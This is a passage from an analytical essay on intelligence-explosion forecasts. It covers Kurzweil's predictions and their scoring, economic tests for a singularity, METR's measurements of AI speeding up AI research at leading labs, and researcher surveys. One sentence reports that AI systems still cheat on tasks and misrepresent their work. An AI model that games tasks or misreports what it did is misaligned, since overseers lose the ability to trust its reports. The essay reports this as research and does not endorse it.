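Yakovenko then replaces the infinity with his own prediction, a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. No evidence supports the fall, which results from his choice of a function whose second half mirrors its first. The population has probably passed his peak already, since his last figure is 8.06 billion for 2023 and growth has been about 70 million a year. Demographic models, which follow births and deaths, put the peak much later. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the United Nations' projection of 10.3 billion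 in the mid-2080s and a new estimate, by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague, of 9 billion in 2056. These two projected peaks are three decades apart, even though most of the people who will be alive in 2056 have already been born.

### People and ideas

Von Foerster's team suggested that population growth sped up because people who can communicate behave like a coalition playing a game against nature, so a larger population copes better. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact explanation, based on two assumptions, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

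1. Each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use it. The percentage rate at which technology improves is therefore proportional to the number of people.
2. Before modern times, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, because families grew until food ran short again. Population therefore grew about as fast as technology allowed.

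Together these mean that the percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. In symbols, dN/dt = kN², which is the growth equation from the models of AI research with the exponent p equal to 2. Under this equation, the population becomes infinite on a particular date.

Kremer's best evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. All of them started with similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. The regions did rank in order of size, with the Old World ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out.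 But these are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. For example, the Old World also had most of the animals that people could domesticate.

Kremer's account also explains how the acceleration ended. Once people became richer and chose smaller families, new ideas no longer led to extra people who would have more ideas. Industry kept producing machines that could replace farmhands, but none that could replace inventors. World output had been doubling in ever shorter times for thousands of years, and around 1960 those times stopped shrinking.

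This is the best historical argument for taking Good's loop seriously. Growth seems to have accelerated for as long as the extra output went into producing more minds, and AI that can do research would make that possible again. The argument describes a kind of process that could restart the acceleration, but it gives no date. The old loop took a generation to complete and ran on people with roughly the same abilities, so we can't infer the speed of the new one from historical population figures.

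### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil proposed a much broader "law of accelerating returns", in which evolution, technology and computing form one process. Each stage produces better tools for the next, so milestones come faster and faster. In 2005 he charted events from the origin of life to the personal computer, plotting the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down to the present day.

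The usual objection is that he picked the milestones himself. This is a serious objection because the choice of milestones could produce such a line without any acceleration in history. Suppose someone lists one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before, and the chart shows a straight line heading for the present. The person only has to remember recent events in finer detail than old ones to produce this pattern. A list made the same way in the year 1000 would have pointed to a singularity in the year 1000.

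Kurzweil replied with a second chart, which combined fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This removes the suspicion that he chose events to suit himself. It does little to correct the bias toward recent events, since all fifteen lists come from people living at about the same time, who would tend to find the same ones important.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, ask whether Kurzweil's law would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed complex life by many millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have had a small industrial revolution, or a second and worse Black Death might have struck Europe before the Renaissance. If a law fixes the pace of development regardless of such events, much of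 what biologists and historians believe about chance must be wrong. Armstrong and his colleagues searched the literature for any evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with Kurzweil, found none, and concluded that the law is "almost certainly in error".

Accidents may move the dates and leave the general acceleration intact, but Kurzweil needs the dates. He bases them mostly on one part of the law, the exponential growth of computing power, and that part passes the test rather well. It is hard to think of a small change to the last fifty years that would have stopped computers from improving exponentially without ending technological civilisation. The trend even continued through changes in the underlying technology.

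Sustaining that smooth curve took more and more research, though. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists measured the increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers working on it, after adjusting for pay. Thorstad's eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double chip capacity comes from their paper. They found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and individual companies. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by nearly half, so each unit of effort produced about one forty-first as much growth as before.

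So companies kept progress in computing exponential by hiring exponentially more people. Anyone who extends the curve to 2045 assumes either that companies can keep doing this, even though the world's population may have nearly stopped growing by then, or that machines will take over the work. The second assumption may well be right, but it is Good's argument, and the curve is not independent evidence for it.

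### Looking for a singularity in the economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs of an approaching singularity would appear in ordinary economic statistics. Computing gets cheaper every year. If businesses can easily use it in place of labour and other inputs, they should spend a growing share of their money on it, and growth should speed up as computing takes over the economy. If they can't, computing shrinks as a share of the economy, and the parts that improve slowly hold back overall growth. Farming, for example, became enormously more productive but ended up as a tiny part of rich economies.

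He turned this into a series of tests, mostly on American data, and most came out negative. Productivity growth was not speeding up, for instance, and consumers were not moving their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. The exceptions were that owners of capital were getting a larger share of national income and information technology was becoming a larger share of capital. But both trends were so slow that they put any singularity about a century away.

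Nordhaus's data end before companies began to use large language models, so his results describe the effects of spreadsheets and the internet better than those of AI agents. His tests are still good, but they are slow, because an intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies might run for a year or more before it showed up in national accounts. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues of how near the AI research loop is to sustaining itself would be a better early warning, because it addresses the same kind of question for the one industry where the answer would change first.

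### Dates that have come due

| Forecast | Made in | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By 2000, "more probable than not" | Missed |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 1993 | By 2023 | Missed, or narrowly arguable |
| Vinge: the Singularity | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a machine that passes as human in conversation | 1999 | 2029 | Early, by the usual test |
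| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Good's date is the only one that has clearly failed. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 outdo nearly everyone at some intellectual work, including parts of research mathematics, but his definition required a machine to do so at all intellectual work, so his date was at least 25 years too early. But "more probable than not" can mean 51%, and predictions made at 51% should be wrong almost half the time. He also didn't derive the date from any historical trend.

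Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and whether it comes by 2030 depends on which of his meanings one uses. Stripe's founders said the world entered the Singularity in January 2026, which is within Vinge's range, but they meant new businesses, not the superhuman minds Vinge described. By his standard it had not happened by December 2026, with four years of his range left. That range looks much more plausible now than it would have in 2015.

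Kurzweil's 2029 date has done best. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the timeline highly unrealistic. In a 2025 Turing test run by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then said which was which. They mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character. Turing had expected machines to fool 30% of questioners by 2000, so his date was more than twenty years too early and Kurzweil's a few years too late. The bet is harder to win, since its rules call for two-hour interviews. Kurzweil also expected machines to succeed by copying the way the brain is built, whereas these systems learned mostly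 from enormous amounts of text, so we should hesitate to credit his theory for getting the date about right.

Ray Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 starts from his estimate that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much computing power, and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year would add a billion times the brainpower of all humanity, which he called the Singularity.

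This estimate extends a price curve and treats calculations as intelligence, the step Walsh objected to with his example of a speeded-up dog. It doesn't involve a machine designing another machine, so the date tests the claim that progress keeps accelerating more than it tests Good's claim.

Other people's dates give no reason for more confidence. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely, did not converge, and looked the same whether experts or amateurs had made them. Their review predates the recent progress, but the dates in the table were all predicted even earlier.

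### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Unusually, Kurzweil has made enough short-range predictions to have a track record. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail, and volunteers have since assessed the accuracy of its predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues divided the text on 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers, each given a randomly ordered list, made 531 judgements. In 2020, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements about 2019.

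| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

His ten-year predictions were right or nearly right 42% of the time. His twenty-year predictions were unsurprisingly less accurate, at 24%. The 2019 volunteers disagreed with one another a fair amount, but they unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual presence or touch. These were that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, that people could mistake a projected person for one physically in the room, that a fully convincing tactile environment would be widely available, that people would commonly use these technologies for medical examinations and sex, and that they would often prefer them even with a human partner nearby. The highest-rated statement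 was that a human underclass would still exist. The second highest, about encryption, databases and the loss of privacy, was considerably harder to foresee in 1999.

Kurzweil scores his own predictions far higher. In his tally for 2009, which IEEE Spectrum printed, he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. He counts the first two groups as successes, for a score of 102 out of 108, or 94%. In a later count, he gave himself 127 out of 147.

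The book's two scores, 94% and 42%, differ partly because of how the deadline was treated. "Essentially correct" meant that the thing would happen within a few years, and without those 13 predictions his score falls to 82%. But Armstrong's volunteers were also lenient about the deadline, accepting anything that had come true by 2011, so most of the gap must have other causes.

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions comes from how one reads ordinary words. He had written that eyeglasses with built-in displays would project images into people's eyes. When a blogger questioned this, he replied that some such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. He defended "commonly used" translation software for phone calls by pointing to apps that had appeared at the end of 2009. He also said that three-dimensional chips were already common, though a market forecast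 quoted by IEEE Spectrum put them at about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. A forecaster will be right about nearly everything if "X is in use" means that somebody somewhere has one, but a reader in 1999 who was deciding whether to start a company would have understood the phrase differently.

The score also depends on how the predictions are divided. Different people split the same set into 108, 147 or 172 items. In the comments under *Assessing Kurzweil*, a LessWrong forum post about the 2009 results, one reader describes four statements, the last three of which depend on the first. If the first fails, a generous marker counts one mistake and a strict one counts four. Splitting can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked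 the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil a point for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

The score also depends on who judges the predictions. A second group assessed the 2009 predictions through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for volunteer work, and rated only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues give this result less weight because the group did not receive the predictions in random order. The two groups of outsiders differed by twelve points on the same text, but each differed much more from Kurzweil. I see no reading of the evidence that makes his own figure fair.

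These percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can raise his score with safe statements, or by predicting the same trend many times in slightly different words. IEEE Spectrum makes this complaint about Kurzweil's most admired success, his 1990 forecast of a society that would shop, study and look things up over computer networks. The French were already doing this on the Minitel network. Their government had begun to hand out free terminals in 1981, and almost three million were in use by 1987. Armstrong and colleagues, however, thought that many of the 2009 predictions were quite specific, and that 42% was therefore impressive. Settling the matter would require a set of rival forecasts from 1999 about the same subjects.

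Whether a prediction is judged correct can also depend on when it is checked. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote by 2019. Both predictions were wrong that year but came true for a while in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could have predicted from trends in computing.

According to another comment under *Assessing Kurzweil*, Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. He expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in chips, and they didn't. But he correctly predicted that neural networks, good speech recognition and machine translation would be in wide use by 2019, although the methods available when he wrote gave little reason to expect this.

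That makes it hard to correct his remaining dates by a simple rule. Some readers of the 2019 results suggested that he is basically right but expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. This rule would move his 1999 forecast of a machine that passes as human from 2029 to 2059, which is already far too late. His predictions about touch and virtual presence, however, may take even longer than the rule allows.

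## Measurements of AI doing AI research

An intelligence explosion would show up inside AI companies long before it showed up in the national accounts that Nordhaus examined. Since 2025, several companies have published figures on how they use AI to build AI. The figures measure three different things: how much of the work AI does, how much faster researchers work, and how much faster AI improves. AI can do most of the work while the pace of improvement hardly changes, but news reports tend to treat the three measures as one.

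### AI's share of the work

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A securities filing that Infobae reported in October put the share at over 90% for September and said that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimated how much of its whole research and development effort its model Claude leads, with people supervising from a distance. The estimate rose from 1% or less in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact level is doubtful, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in about half a year.

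OpenAI published a report on its own research in September. Willison (2026) singled out its chart showing that the median researcher's use of coding agents there had grown sharply during the year. The phrase "AI writes the code" can mislead. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

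Another problem with measuring AI's share of the work is that cheap labour changes which jobs are worth doing, as a reader of Redwood Research's blog objected. If engineers ask AI for a thousand small programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI's share of the code rises, but the research may be no further along.

### Why progress rises so much less

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI-written code takes none of their time, not even to check it. If AI writes 80% of the code, a week's work takes 60% of a week, so researchers work 1.67 times as fast.

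Better software also depends on experiments, which need computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers and experiments matter equally. In that model, software progress is only 1.29 times as fast, the square root of 1.67. If half of AI progress comes from software and half from increasing the computing power used for training, AI as a whole improves 1.15 times as fast.

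| AI's share of the code | Speed of researchers | Speed of software progress | Speed of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, progress would be only about a fifth faster. To double the rate of progress under these assumptions, researchers would have to work nine times as fast, which they can't do unless AI also helps to choose ideas, design experiments and interpret the results.

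The amount of code is a clue to whether this is happening. Suppose every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and each takes half of a researcher's time. If writing code took no time, researchers could finish twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code, not 45 times as much. So either extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, for example by letting researchers test ideas instead of thinking them through, or most of the extra code is of little use.

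In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, Thomas Kwa used this kind of reasoning to argue that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive. He noted that he could be wrong if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, if it mostly speeds up low-value code, or if researchers are producing code because it is fun. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

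### How much faster people work

Controlled trials avoid some of this guesswork. The best known is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), in which sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

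Other trials had found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained the most. METR's programmers had years of experience with their own projects, so they had less to gain from a tool without that experience.

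METR started a new trial with better tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR warned that these figures were unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the gain. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. These results are also too old to describe the systems of late 2026.

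The 2025 trial still matters because it found that skilled people could be wrong even about whether AI was making them faster or slower. Much of the evidence from AI companies is staff estimates of their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. A larger survey by METR (2026) asked in three ways how much more value people produced because of AI, which is a better question than how much more they produced. But the answers are still people's estimates of their own work.

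### How much faster AI improves

The most direct measurement of the loop so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

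METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures, which come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

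Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

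Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them and so can't check the strongest evidence for acceleration.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even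 their boldest forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, asked what a doubling would require of the researchers. She starts with software progress two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months researchers must be about ten times as fast. By this she means that each researcher would get through ten working days in one calendar day, which is different from having the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

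Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. It is some support for her estimate, but not much, because her range is wide and METR's own trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. (Kwa's guess that a 3.5-fold speed-up would be enough is for a doubling of research output, without the growth in training compute or the using up of easy ideas.)

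In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any further training, predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. In the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by roughly the same percentage, so steady growth in computing power should bring smaller and smaller drops.

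The sevenfold faster fall in loss is striking, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. However, it doesn't mean that models become useful seven times as fast, and the curve alone can't show whether AI, people or better data caused it. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it expects AI's largest contribution to come later.

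In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been describing something that began after October, or using the term for any AI help with research. Without a new figure for the index, the October report is the better evidence of how fast Google's models were improving.

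| Company | What changed | Reported size | Who did the measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research work that AI leads | From 1% or less to 26% within 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Anthropic | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the old rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| OpenAI | Rate at which pretraining loss falls | About 7 times the old rate | METR, from OpenAI's data |
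| Google DeepMind | Rate of improvement on an internal index | No significant change | Google DeepMind |

The industry's total revenue can grow at a rising rate even when no company's growth rate rises. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold.

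### Is the loop strong enough?

Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. The paper's 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They based this judgement on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who calculated that each point on an index of AI ability made research about 9% more productive, and that an intelligence explosion would need 15% per point.

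Chan and colleagues also give evidence of AI's research ability beyond coding. AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. In some situations, they are better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. One automated system came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. The length of task that AI can complete had been doubling about every three months, and at that rate it would reach several months of expert work by mid-2028.

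However, they note that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 failed some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can solve. They expect AI research to be automated before most other work because nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do research.

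To suggest how large the effect might be, Chan and colleagues ask readers to imagine having a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who work a tenth as fast. Progress would slow dramatically, but that doesn't show that ten times more researchers would speed it up as much. A restaurant with one stove and ten cooks would suffer if nine of them left, but would gain little from hiring ninety more. More researchers could likewise add little to AI progress if they can't make up for scarce computing power, and existing data have not settled how well they can.

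Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster who is usually an optimist, makes the skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He also argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there was no sign of acceleration.

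Of his claims, the one about acceleration has held up least well. He made it on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR published its assessment, and he could not have known what Anthropic's internal data would show. The claim still fits Google's October report, but Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss record both count against it. METR has also examined one of these companies from the inside and concluded that AI is probably causing most of the speed-up.

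His argument about resources is stronger. Progress in chips, crops and medicine has required more and more researchers, and AI has used enormous increases in computing power. Cotra relies on the same point when she says that AI's help has to keep growing to maintain a faster pace, but she thinks it has been growing fast enough. His point about tests is also sound, and Chan and colleagues concede that AI can score well without making anyone more productive.

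Naam's claim about the strength of the loop is his hardest to judge. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the loop at about 60% of the strength it needed, and Naam's put it at 10% to 20%. The two calculations may define strength differently, and both predate the November results. A doubling of research speed doesn't refute his claim, because automating more tasks speeds up research even when the returns to research effort are too low for an explosion. That boost ends when no tasks are left to automate. Naam could therefore be wrong about the acceleration but right that the loop can't sustain itself.

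In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson splits the loop into three links and asks what METR's finding shows about each.

- Better AI supplies more research labour. The evidence for this is now much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate rise in ability brought a large increase in labour.
- More labour produces more research, even if computing power stays the same. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the most pessimistic views of economists. A shortage could still take effect later, and he had always thought this more likely.
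- More research produces better AI. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress simply being easier than expected, for example in reinforcement learning, so this link also looks slightly stronger.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and that an intelligence explosion afterwards is somewhat more likely, though "far from inevitable". This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it explains why people who agree about METR's result can still disagree about what comes next.

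Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will get worse as companies add more agents and computing power, because more of the work will be repeated or lost. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the prediction in the short run, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning.

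Lifland and colleagues went further than Davidson and now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They used several methods, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods draw heavily on evidence about one company, Anthropic: METR's estimate for it, its measurements of its own automation, and its staff's reports of their own speed. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because if Anthropic or its data is unusual, most of the dates will be wrong together.

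### What the companies keep back

Anthropic gave METR far more access than outsiders normally get, and METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

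The public and private versions of a report have already differed in an important way once. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

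METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

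The companies have motives both to overstate and to understate their progress, so a suspicious reader could explain away a high figure or a low one. Rapid progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, but admitting to a dangerous rate of progress attracts regulators. Independent testing helps, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. To find out how hard a two-week task is, for example, testers need skilled people who will spend two weeks on it.

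Chan and colleagues want governments to require the companies to report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does, how quickly software efficiency improves, and how they split spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Data on that split would improve estimates of the returns to research effort, on which forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend. They say existing reporting rules either do not properly cover the companies' internal use of AI or do not specify what the companies must measure.

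## Who expects a Singularity: surveys of researchers and studies of believers

Outsiders cannot see most of what AI companies know about their own progress, so they often ask researchers what they expect. Surveys suggest that researchers are more divided about a "fast takeoff" than the blogger Noah Smith implied. When he published Naam's skeptical essay, he introduced it by describing a "widespread belief" in such a takeoff among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

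### What researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team wrote to people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Each person received only some of the questions, to keep the questionnaire short, so about 300 answered those on an explosion.

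Respondents had to suppose that unaided machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument was "broadly correct" at 41% to 60%.

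| Median answer, supposing machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

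Researchers' answers about what would happen after machines outdid people at every task hardly changed in seven years, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds of the survey. Between those two rounds, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of reaching that level moved from 2060 to 2047.

The medians were stable, but respondents disagreed a lot. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the middle half of the answers in the 2016 round ranged from 5% to 50% for explosive progress within two years, and from 1% to 25% for AI vastly better than humans.

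Respondents also thought explosive technological progress within two years was twice as likely as vastly superior machines. In Good's 1965 argument, the machines get much cleverer first, but many researchers apparently had in mind something closer to his 1962 prediction of an "explosive development in science", which large numbers of merely competent machines might bring about.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less work by researchers and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. An AI workforce mainly supplies more research work, so anyone who accepts these answers should expect less from automating research. That is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion,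 though few respondents may have made the connection. But suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, so some of them may have misunderstood the question.

### How wording moves the answers

The date of 2047 depends heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The second group gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious.

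The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers named the year by which machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave a probability for each of several fixed years, their combined forecast put the even chance 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two results because nobody knows which is more accurate. They also concede that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

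Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized AI Impacts for asking about human extinction, arguing that the question itself promotes the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that the organization had used four wordings of the question, with a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the result on one badly phrased question, but it does not show what researchers would have said if nobody had raised the subject.

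*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes how the centre's team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Extinction was not their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something nearly certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

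### The expert panel

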